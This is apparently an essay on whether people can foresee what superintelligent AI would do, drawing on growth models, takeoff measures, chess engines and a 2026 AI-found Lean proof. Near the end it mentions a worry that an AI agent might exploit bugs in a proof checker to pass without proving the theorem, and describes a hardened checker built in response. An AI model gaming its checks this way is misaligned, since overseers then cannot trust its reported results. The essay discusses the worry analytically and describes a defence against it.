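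The names of the modes come from what historians know about how people lived, not from the growth curve. A farmer with Hanson's method and perfect records might have worked out that a much faster mode was coming, but could not have predicted factories, railways or trade unions from that. Hanson's extrapolation likewise gives a doubling time for the next mode, but not what anyone, or anything, would be producing.

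Roodman went back to hyperbolic growth but added random shocks, such as plagues, and treated real history as one of many paths they might have produced. He used estimates of total world output since 10,000 BCE. His preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes about two thirds as long.

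In the model, chance can shift the timing by thousands of years. Roodman shows twenty simulated histories that all start from the real output of 10,000 BCE. In one, output reaches infinity by 3000 BCE, while in others it still hasn't by 5000 CE. When he starts the simulations from 2019, the median date at which output reaches infinity is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. The chance that it never does is 1 in 10⁶⁹.

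That last number isn't a real-world probability, because Roodman's calculation allows for random events and errors in fitting the equation, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong, which is surely more likely than 1 in 10⁶⁹. Von Foerster's formula also had a small margin of error, but population growth later stopped following it.

Recent growth has in fact been slower than the model predicts, as Roodman points out. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7% a year. By the rule given above, with *B* at 0.55, that leaves about 50 years until infinity. To leave 28 years, and so reach it in 2047, growth in 2019 would have had to be about 6.5%. (This is a rough check, because it ignores the model's random shocks and depreciation.)

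The model also underestimates the industrial revolution. When it is fitted only to earlier data, actual output in 1820 falls at about the 95th percentile of its simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 falls above the 90th. Growth was faster than the model expects in the nineteenth century and has been steadier than it expects recently, which looks more like Hanson's separate modes than one smooth acceleration. If that is right, past growth gives less reason to expect a particular date and more reason to expect any new acceleration to be a jump.

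Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, but he takes his result to mean that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it might either grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. If output did reach a thousand trillion dollars, the equation would fit equally well whether that output belonged to billions of rich people or to machines that had outlived them.

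### Closing the loop again

Since the 1960s, a larger economy has no longer led to a correspondingly larger population. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that this cancelled the singularity in von Foerster's formula. Before then, more people produced more ideas, those ideas created wealth, and that wealth supported more people. The last step stopped working when richer families had fewer children. AI might restore it, because a company could spend its money on more machines to do research.

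In one growth model that Sandberg describes, growth can become hyperbolic without any extra people. A fixed number of people work with a growing stock of capital, such as machinery. The yearly amount of new technology is proportional to the capital used for research, raised to a power β, times existing technology, raised to a power θ. If capital grows roughly in line with technology, a doubling of technology multiplies the yearly amount of new technology by 2 to the power β + θ. Growth becomes hyperbolic when β + θ is more than 1, because each doubling of technology then more than doubles that yearly amount.

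β is likely to be small while machines only assist human researchers, and could be much larger once they replace them. That is the strongest reason to think that AI could change the rate of growth when electricity and computers apparently didn't. But it is a reason to expect a change in β, and doesn't show that the sum would exceed 1.

### How to measure a takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorted takeoffs by calendar time. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The start and end of a takeoff could be hard to date, since a machine may be far better than people at mathematics but worse at running a shop.

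In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed that needs only economic statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. "Slow" is relative, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year.

By this test, hyperbolic growth is slow even though it heads for infinity, because the doubling times shrink step by step. With Roodman's value of *B*, the four-year doubling would begin about 13 years before the infinite date and the one-year doubling about 3 years before it. A sharp switch from Hanson's 15-year doublings to 55-day ones would be fast, because no four-year doubling would come first as a warning. How much notice people would get therefore depends heavily on which of these two readings of history is right.

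Bostrom's and Christiano's measures can also classify the same takeoff differently. A machine might go from human ability to superintelligence in a weekend and then have to wait ten years for people to build enough factories. That takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's measure but slow by Christiano's.

Software could improve without the delay of building factories. Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, have studied a possible intelligence explosion in which AI systems improve AI software while the supply of chips stays the same. The crucial quantity, usually called *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

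Suppose that AI systems do all of this research, that they work twice as fast whenever their software becomes twice as efficient, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the one before, and ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take about 26 months. If *r* is 0.75, each doubling takes about 26% longer than the one before, and the same improvement takes about seventeen and a half years.

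Both values of *r* are invented, and both are compatible with research getting steadily harder. A modest disagreement about *r* changes the forecast from two years to seventeen. People can estimate *r* from past research, but humans did most of that work, and *r* may change once machines do all of it or as software approaches the best that its hardware allows. Forecasters who knew *r* precisely still wouldn't know what anyone would use the thousandfold better software for.

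### Do the easy gains run out?

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Hanson criticized the argument that an engineer could redesign itself to be 1% smarter, then do so again a little faster, and so on to infinity. The argument assumes that each 1% is equally hard, but people usually find the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and factory workers improve quickly at first and then more slowly. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades, but Moore's law hadn't accelerated, because their design tasks had become harder too.

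The philosopher David Thorstad develops this objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and that physical limits eventually stop any improvement. He concludes that the claim that self-improvement will accelerate for a long time needs much better evidence than its supporters have given.

Progress gets harder in these examples, but an intelligence explosion requires only that it doesn't get harder too quickly. When *r* is 1.5, each doubling of efficiency requires 59% more total research than the last, but progress still accelerates because the researchers have become twice as fast. Roodman similarly argues that falling returns to research can coexist with accelerating growth in the whole economy if enough of the extra output is reinvested.

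Moore's law is weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reason. Suppose the total research on chips doubles every four years while their performance doubles every two. Performance then grows at a steady rate, even though *r* is 2. The rate stays constant because progress depends on the number of human engineers, which better chips barely affect. If the chips did the engineering, the same returns would produce an explosion.

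Thorstad's physical limits rule out endless growth but still allow a short burst of rapid growth. A limit ten doublings away, for example, would allow a thousandfold improvement. The objection would matter more if the limit were close, and whether it is close is a separate empirical question for each technology.

Hanson's argument was also more about a particular mechanism than about speed. He doubted that one clever machine, or a small group of them, would get far ahead of everyone else. But he accepted that growth rates may rise as the world economy gets larger, and a few months earlier he had suggested that the economy might soon double every few months.

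In the same 1998 discussion, the philosopher Max More argued that even if superintelligence appeared suddenly, it would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, find money, and work with slower people and organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

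A simple calculation shows how strong this objection can be. If a tenth of the work in a project has to happen at its old speed, and machines do the rest instantly, the project still takes a tenth as long as before. Applied to the whole economy, the same limit would turn a 20-year doubling into a two-year one. It seems fair to call that a surge, although it would mean growth of about 41% a year.

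The tenth might shrink, though. Businesses were slow to benefit from computers largely because millions of people had to learn new ways of working, but a company staffed by copies of one program could retrain them all at once. With a better theory, researchers can also replace some experiments with calculations. More's argument is most convincing for things like clinical trials, where it may take five years to learn whether a patient survives for five years, however quickly the researchers think.

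## Theoretical arguments that smarter minds cannot be predicted

Growth curves can't settle whether people could foresee what a superintelligence would do. Most arguments that people couldn't are based on the nature of minds and knowledge. Several rely on the idea that if you could foresee a particular thing, you would already have it. This is often true, but it rules out less than it seems to.

### Deep Blue's next move

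IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. Yudkowsky used it as the example when stating the strong claim of the Event Horizon school. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. If you could always predict Deep Blue's next move, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move yourself.
2. You can't play as well as Deep Blue.
3. So you can't always predict its next move.
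4. A superintelligence would be to everyone, in every field, what Deep Blue is to you in chess.
5. So the future after superintelligence is absolutely unpredictable.

The first three steps are sound. Someone with a second copy of Deep Blue could predict its every move by running the copy, but that person and the copy would together play exactly as well as Deep Blue. This method also can't predict the first superintelligence before it exists, because nobody will have a copy to run.

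Still, the argument depends heavily on the word "always". Suppose a good amateur can guess 90% of Deep Blue's moves. If the guesses are independent, the chance of guessing every move in a 40-move game is about 1.5%, and the moves the amateur misses may be the ones that win. So a forecaster could correctly predict most of a superior mind's actions without being close to its equal.

The bigger problem is step 5, because the future includes outcomes as well as the actions that lead to them. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart, and would guess the same next move for either of them in any position. Yet he expects Kasparov to win, and this is a real prediction because a draw or a loss would count against it. Similarly, if a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know,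 you may be unable to predict any of the turns and still predict that you will end up at the airport.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an explanatory page on the theory of advanced AI, defines the term as being unable to foresee a more capable agent's actions while being able to foresee some of their results. The page quotes Vinge's memory of trying to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, which the editor John Campbell rejected with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A novelist has to write the character's actual words and schemes, which Vingean uncertainty makes impossible to foresee, while predicting only how the story ends is easier.

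Arbital also describes a player called RandomBlue. Before each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. You therefore assign the same probabilities to both players' moves on any single turn, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, its search has probably found something you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* likewise distinguishes the surprises of an intelligent agent from noise.

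One commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* saw nothing strange in being able to predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The comparison is a good one, and it helps show that such a forecast depends on knowing what the thermostat is for, having reason to think it works, and assuming that nobody will leave the windows open in cold weather.

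The evidence of Kasparov's ability is his long record of wins. The first superintelligence would have no such record, and it might have rivals. If two copies of Deep Blue play each other, you know both players' goals and abilities but still can't predict which will win.

Vinge once suggested that a mark of the world after the Singularity might be that people could attain any goal they could state, provided success could be measured objectively. He couldn't remember whether he had said this himself or given it to a character. In 1998 he accepted that some clear goals would remain out of reach. Vinge forecast only the results, not how anyone would achieve them.

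### When nobody knows the goal

You can predict that the car will stop at the airport only because you know that your friend wants to take you there. To see how much depends on this, let *g* be a goal that an agent might have and *O* an outcome. The probability of the outcome is then

P(*O*) = the sum, over all possible goals *g*, of P(*g*) × P(*O* given *g*)

The only goal to consider for Kasparov is winning, so the sum has just one term. That term is the chance that such a good player wins, and it does not refer to his moves.

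Suppose your friend is driving to one of ten equally likely places, including the airport, and gets to the right one 99% of the time. The chance that the car stops at the airport is just under 10%. A perfect driver would only raise it to 10%.

Greater ability can even make the outcome harder to predict. Suppose the world stays as it is unless an agent succeeds in changing it into one of ten other states, and you have no idea which one the agent wants. If the agent succeeds 1% of the time, you can be 99% sure the world will stay as it is. If it succeeds 99% of the time, no outcome has a probability above 10%. This is close to Nielsen's definition of complete unpredictability, in which all outcomes are equally likely. Vingean uncertainty therefore answers the Deep Blue argument only for someone who knows something about what the agent wants, or about what agents with many different goals would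 do.

Arbital's example of the latter is a well-made alien machine of unknown purpose. Someone who found superconducting cables in it could still infer that they were an efficient way to move electricity. Likewise, your friend's car will need fuel whichever of the ten places they are driving to.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on the risks of advanced AI, rely on a similar idea in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The introduction, which has an online companion called *Resources for Introduction*, distinguishes hard calls from easy calls. For instance, it is easy to predict that an ice cube will melt in a cup of tea, but hard to predict the path of each molecule. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, the blogger Lincoln Quirk quotes them as saying that half of physics is like that, because "we know where almost all paths lead".

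In terms of the formula, a call is easy if P(*O* given *g*) is close to 1 for nearly every goal the agent might have. P(*O*) is then high even if you have no idea which goal it has. Quirk objects that the comparison with physics suggests the certainty of a natural law, and the objection seems fair. Physicists can count the possible arrangements of the molecules and show that in almost all of them the ice has melted. Nobody has a comparable count of the goals a superintelligence might have, let alone knows how likely its training is to produce each one. But if somebody could show that nearly all those goals led to the same outcome, they could forecast it without being as clever as the agent.

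### People and goldfish

Vinge's other argument was an analogy. Goldfish can't understand human affairs, however much time they have. Posthumans, the superhuman minds that might succeed people, would be as far above people as people are above goldfish. So if a mind can't understand one far enough above it, people could never understand posthumans.

In 1998, Hanson doubted the premise that minds form a single ladder on which each one is incomprehensible to those far below it. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express and work out an enormous range of things, and much more restricted ones. In his view, goldfish don't understand people because they can't think abstractly at all. Humans can, so a mind far above ours would not necessarily be incomprehensible to us. He pointed out that even some very stupid computer programs can understand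 nearly anything if someone explains it in enough detail.

Damien Sullivan made the same case in terms of computers. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program, given enough time and memory, and Sullivan thought that people could act as one. If so, a superhuman would differ from a person as a new computer differs from an old one, and not in kind, as any computer differs from a wristwatch. He proposed that all undamaged humans and other sentient beings can comprehend the same things, with the corollary that he might never know if he was wrong.

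The physicist David Deutsch states the boldest version of the idea in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He calls people "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. Extra speed and memory would help, but people can get those from computers. On this view, a posthuman could understand far more than people do, but nothing that people could never come to understand.

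But something a person can do in principle may take a very long time. Suppose a machine performs a billion steps a second and a person with a pencil performs one. The person would need about 32 years to repeat one second of the machine's work, and about 2.7 million years to repeat a day of it. Someone who did this for a chess program would know every step and might still have no idea why it moved its bishop. Sullivan accepted that some ideas might have too many parts for a human memory to hold. So universality is a good reply to the claim that people could never understand a superhuman mind, but a weaker reply to the claim that they won't understand it within days.

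Prediction doesn't always require understanding. Hal Finney argued on the 1998 mailing list that insects predict people fairly well, at the level of detail that matters to insects. Butterflies avoid large animals, which works because some of the people who approach them want to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside people without understanding them. Finney concluded that humans might likewise predict some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour without coming close to understanding posthuman thought.

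Finney's example is less reassuring given what butterflies don't predict. Avoiding large animals doesn't protect them when people turn a meadow into a car park, and habitat loss matters far more to most butterflies than nets do. Natural selection also had millions of generations to build the avoidance instinct, and a great many butterflies died in the process. People forecasting the first superintelligence won't get those trials. The example refutes the strong unknowability claim but fits the modest one well, including the possibility that what we can foresee isn't what matters most.

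Bostrom described how posthumans could be mostly predictable even if people today could not fully comprehend them. Suppose posthumans arranged all the matter they controlled to produce as much pleasure as possible. People today might be unable to imagine what those experiences would feel like, and in that respect would be in the goldfish's position. But if they knew that posthumans valued this pleasure, they could still predict that posthumans would arrange matter to produce it. Working out which physical structures would produce the most pleasure might be much harder.

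Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson, but he listed some points in favour of the strong claim. He apologised that several of them depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, especially on analogies with distributed computer systems. Such assumptions are an awkward basis for the strong claim, because arguing from the nature of superhuman minds that nobody can know anything about them requires already knowing something about them.

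Vinge's analogy with distributed systems raises a separate difficulty for forecasts based on goals. In a 1996 essay, he imagined a worldwide network of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, in which selves merge to work on a large problem and then split again. It isn't clear whose goal a forecaster should look for in such a network. But Vinge based the network partly on the business corporation. Corporations also merge, split and replace their staff, yet people can predict a good deal about them, such as that an airline will try to fill its seats.

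### Two attempted proofs

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, in the preface to his book *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking theories that claimed to have found laws of historical destiny, Marxism among them. In brief:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
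3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.

The second premise rests on the idea that people can't know today what they will discover only tomorrow, because knowing it would mean they had already discovered it. Popper argues more carefully that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

That version of Popper's argument is about self-prediction. A teacher can often predict what a class will know by the summer, because the teacher knows it already. A superintelligence might predict human discoveries in the same way. But by Popper's argument, the best-informed mind, or a whole society with nobody ahead of it, could not predict its own future knowledge this way.

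People can also know that a discovery is coming without knowing its content. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers, so you can be confident that mathematicians with faster computers will find one larger than the largest known today. But if you could name that number and prove that it is prime, you would have found it yourself.

Popper said that his argument left room for many social predictions, such as an economist's prediction that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. It ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge affects history. New knowledge would have a very large effect if a superintelligence discovered more in a year than people had in a century. But the argument applies just as well to the steam engine, so it gives no reason to think that superintelligence would create a new kind of barrier to prediction.

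Deutsch largely agrees with Popper here, although he rejects the idea of incomprehensible minds. He calls attempts to foresee what depends on future knowledge "prophecy" rather than prediction. His agreement with Popper is consistent with his rejection of incomprehensible minds, because people can understand an explanation when they hear it even if they could not have thought of it beforehand.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offers a proof that superintelligent AI is unpredictable in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He defines unpredictability as the inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions a system will take, even for someone who knows its final goals. He argues that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could also make those decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. Since a superintelligence is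 by definition smarter than any person, he concludes that no person can accurately predict its decisions.

This argument has the same form as the Deep Blue argument, but it relies on a definition instead of chess results. It shows at most that no person can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, so people might still be able to predict most of them, or any particular one. For example, a superintelligence whose goal is to answer correctly will say 56 when asked for seven times eight. Yampolskiy writes that his result leaves better-than-random statistical prediction possible, and that people can predict some things about the AI systems they design.

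He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a predictor's surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. This can hold only for actions, not outcomes. As a chess player gets further ahead of its opponent, its moves may become more surprising, but the result becomes easier to predict.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". His proof doesn't establish this, because people can sometimes be sure that all of a system's actions will have a certain property without knowing which actions it will take. Deep Blue's programmers didn't know its next move, but they could make sure it would be legal. It is much less clear whether anyone could do the same for safety, partly because "safe" is much harder to define than "legal".

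In the same paper, Yampolskiy discusses what Arbital calls strong cognitive uncontainability. An agent has this property if it can succeed by using facts that people don't know, so that they wouldn't see that its plan would work even if they were shown it in advance. One argument for expecting this of a superintelligence is that people in the tenth century couldn't have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, although human brains were much the same in both. Someone in the tenth century who heard of a plan to prevent smallpox by giving people a cow disease would have had no reason to expect it to work.

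This seems a better reason for caution than the goldfish argument, because it requires only that important facts remain to be found, not a mysterious new kind of thought. Even so, it applies mainly to predictions about methods. A tenth-century forecaster could have predicted that people a thousand years later would still want to avoid smallpox, and that they would probably succeed if they ever knew enough.

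### A horizon that moves

Bostrom pointed out in 1997 that a horizon depends on the observer, so people may later be able to foresee what they can't foresee today. Alexander Chislenko, another of the thirteen commentators of 1998, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" partly for this reason. He thought that the Singularity had in effect already arrived for most people, since they had no useful model of where technology was taking them, but that research organisations might come to predict the whole system better than any before them. Sullivan, like Lorrey, thought that people who were causing a singularity could keep up with it, unlike a chimpanzee that stands still while early humans drive it extinct.

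A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten notes that weather forecasters still can't predict the weather six months ahead, but that their six-day forecasts are much better than was possible in 1990. The commenter accepts that there must be some limit to forecasting that nobody will ever pass, but thinks it unclear whether that limit is close to the present one or far beyond it.

The atmosphere doesn't become more intelligent as meteorologists improve, but AI could improve both forecasters and the minds whose behaviour they have to forecast. The forecasting horizon might then get longer or shorter. If Popper is right, even the most advanced observer can't foresee their own discoveries, so at least one observer will always have a horizon.

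A later AI might make predictions for people who couldn't make them themselves, much as meteorologists do for people who know nothing about air pressure. People trust weather forecasts because they can compare earlier ones with what happened. If a superintelligence described what the world would be like under its influence, the description would be closer to a promise than a forecast, and it would be useful only if the system was honest.

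Better foresight later also can't help with decisions people have to make now. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that an intelligence explosion would raise important and hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, and that people can't always leave these to future AI systems. People have to decide how to build the first superintelligence, for example, with the foresight they have before it exists.

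### Acting without knowing anything

Bostrom argues that if the strong claim were true, trying to steer the transition would be useless. The same would apply to pressing ahead, because no choice would make a good distant result more likely. Only the effects before the point where prediction fails would count, and a person who cared about those could still have strong views.

The view that the world after a Singularity cannot be predicted is hard to hold consistently. In a 2007 talk, Vinge called long-term thinking impractical in a Singularity future, yet he also said that space settlement would probably be important there, "but embedded in inconceivabilities".

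In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that we can know almost nothing about where AI will lead. He wrote that nobody at the beginning of printing or of fossil fuels had any real idea of the changes they would bring. He thinks "radical agnosticism is the correct response" to predictions of a high risk that AI will destroy humanity, because every specific scenario is unlikely, including that one. He added that destruction is much easier to describe than a functioning society, so people who reason about the future from a blank slate tend to talk themselves into pessimism. He concluded that "we should take the plunge."

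Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He describes the fallacy as arguing that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He looked for a better version of Cowen's argument and tested three candidates, mostly by imagining that astronomers had spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth.

The first argument is that things very rarely kill all of humanity, so the estimated chance should stay low without strong evidence. But nobody has a base rate for what happens when alien starships arrive, and for AI there are at least two base rates, which support opposite conclusions. Of about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none has killed everyone. Alexander says that on all of the roughly dozen occasions when a human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one, the older species was wiped out. Choosing between these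 comparisons requires arguing that one fits AI better, which an agnostic can't do.

The second candidate is that extinction has a chance of about 1% because it is only one of perhaps a hundred possibilities. The aliens might instead be scientists, missionaries or long dead. Counting outcomes is again the problem, since anyone could lower the estimated risk as far as they liked by inventing more stories. The third candidate is that a claim without proof should get a probability of zero. Alexander compares this to saying early in 2020 that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

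Cowen's case rests on forecasts as well as agnosticism. He argued that the recent period of stability was ending anyway, so staying put wasn't an option. He thought that AI could bring immense benefits and help with other dangers, that it might prolong American power, and that waiting could mean a more Chinese version of the same problems. He also expects the good from radical new technology to considerably outweigh the bad. And he has funded work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, which makes sense only if such work can improve what happens.

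In practice, Cowen seems to hold the modest unknowability claim and to apply it more strictly to pessimists than to himself. *0. Introduction*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more charitable account of his agnosticism as a point about method. If history is as complex and dependent on context as deep study suggests, people may overestimate their ability to forecast social change. This worry is reasonable, but it also applies to forecasts of immense benefits.

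Alexander's own rule has a problem too. He says that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, you should give it a probability of 50%. The rule would give a total probability of 150% to the statements that AI will kill everyone, that it will rule over everyone, and that it will leave everyone alone, even though at most one of them can be true. Alexander doesn't apply the rule to AI himself. He estimated a 33% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and defended that number as the result of having thought about the question a lot.

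*Should you go with your best guess?* argues for another option, leaving some beliefs indeterminate when any precise number would be too arbitrary. You might say only that the risk is between 1% and 60%. This is more honest about ignorance, but it can make decisions harder, because an expensive precaution may be worthwhile if the risk is 60% and wasteful if it is 1%.

But you can sometimes know that a precaution would reduce a risk without knowing how large the risk is. Few drivers could say how likely they are to crash this year, but they can be confident that a seat belt will help if they do. A precaution that cut the risk from AI by a fifth, whatever its size, would turn a range of 1% to 60% into one of 0.8% to 48%. If the precaution had almost no drawbacks, that would be reason enough to take it. The strong claim implies that nobody could know even that a precaution would help, because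 that would be useful knowledge about the world after superintelligence.

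## Observations of machines that outperform people

People have lived with machines that beat them at chess since the 1990s, so there is some evidence about what a weaker mind can foresee of a stronger one. Chess players also have a precise way to predict results, the rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. A player's rating goes up after better results than expected and down after worse ones. Let *D* be the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, the stronger player's expected score per game is

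*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

For equal players, *D* is zero and *E* is 0.5. For a gap of 800 points, *E* is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. In a hundred games the weaker player can therefore expect about one point, perhaps from two draws. The weaker player can predict this score before the first game, but can't predict the moves that will lead to it.

In the Elo formula, every 400 rating points of difference multiplies the odds by ten, so it can predict games between players who have never met. If Anna scores ten points for every one of Ben's, and Ben does the same against Carla, Anna should score about a hundred for every one of Carla's. The best chess engines have ratings of around 3,600 on lists where they mostly play one another, and the best people have ratings a little over 2,800. The two scales are separate, so the gap of about 800 is only a rough guide to the difference in strength.

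The formula also assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. If the stronger player begins without a queen, the ratings no longer give the expected score, and a much weaker player may well win.

### Teaching grandmasters

In ordinary positions, good players often choose the same move as an engine, because many moves, such as recapturing a piece, are obvious. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) includes a small measurement for hard positions, although its main aim was to find out whether top players could learn chess ideas that only a machine had. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and it combines this with a search through possible continuations.

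The researchers extracted the ideas in four steps:

1. They collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. By Elo's formula the stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker one, so these positions probably depend on something the program learned late in its training.
2. They compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search rated best with worse ones. At each step, the network's internal state is a long list of numbers, *z*. They looked for a list of weights, *v*, with as many zeros as possible, that gave a higher weighted total *v* · *z* along the best continuation than along the others, or a lower one if the plan was to avoid something. Each such *v* was a candidate "concept".
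3. They tried to teach each concept to an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating it. They trained the early version on some of these positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1% of what was left, so fewer than 2% of the candidates survived.

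Four of the world's best grandmasters then tried to find the best move in 12 or 16 positions, four for each concept. Next they saw AlphaZero's continuations for those positions, without explanation in words. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
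|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Before the teaching, some of the best players alive anticipated the machine's move in 13 of 52 positions, or 25%. The researchers had picked positions that were likely to be hard for people, so the figure for a normal game would be higher. The 25% also includes only exact matches. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, notes that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move but then chose another.

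After the teaching, the total rose to 24 of 51, or 47%. All four players improved, but the first accounts for nearly half of the gain. The other three together went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, and if the teaching had done nothing, chance would still produce a difference that large about one time in seven. The researchers also didn't have a comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, although they did make that comparison when they taught the early version of the program. The players may simply have learned to look for strange moves, a possibility that Schut and colleagues mention. They call their result only a proof of concept, which seems right, because it is decent evidence that people can learn something from a superhuman player's examples but weak evidence of how much.

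In one of the positions, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, where a black pawn could attack it, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The lesson was that this detour, which looks like a waste of time, weakens Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved.

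A strong player can follow that explanation after seeing the moves, but the concept itself is harder to state. The researchers admit that it isn't clear exactly what this position has in common with another one illustrating the same concept. People can therefore understand a machine's individual decisions without grasping the general idea that connects them.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports, however, that many human chess concepts can be found in AlphaZero's network, even though nothing in its training rewarded it for playing like a person. This is weak evidence against comparing people to goldfish. But AlphaZero and people play the same game, and minds that faced different problems might have less in common.

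### Four abilities

The grandmasters first tried to foresee AlphaZero's choices and later tried to understand them. Those are different abilities, and the mathematics of 2026 provides examples of two more:

- foreseeing a result
- checking it once somebody has produced it
- understanding it afterwards
- foreseeing its effects

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the claim that a function encoding the prime numbers equals zero only at points on a particular line, apart from some zeros that mathematicians already understood. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude. Most mathematicians had long expected the hypothesis to be true but had not foreseen the proof.

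Experts don't always foresee the answer either. Many computer scientists were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2, but it is 9/4. The exponent measures how quickly the work grows as the tables of numbers being multiplied get larger. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that he doubted his colleagues but had no strong argument for a higher number.

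Alpöge's proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Someone who read one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to get through it. One independent checking program went through the exported proof in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Volunteers had established that:

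1. the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis
2. the code compiles
3. the code proves that statement and not a subtly different one
4. several independent checkers accept the proof

People's mathematical judgement matters most for the first of these. The statement is short, and experts had vetted it before anyone had a proof. They could tell that Claude had succeeded without trusting it or following its argument. Simple arithmetic can also be easier to check than to work out. Finding two factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but checking that 83 times 97 equals 8,051 takes only seconds.

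However, a check is only as reliable as the program that does it. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, including bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that has to approve every proof. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked, but built a new checker anyway, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false result. The Riemann proof passed that checker too. So people can make their checks very hard for a cleverer system to fool, at least when they can define exactly what being fooled would mean.

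People have been slower to understand the proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that it was almost unreadable and that Alpöge had released no paper to explain it. Alpöge first said the proof was more than 250,000 pages long, then said that this had been a joke and that the real figure was 60,000. Alpöge also wrote of those pages, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

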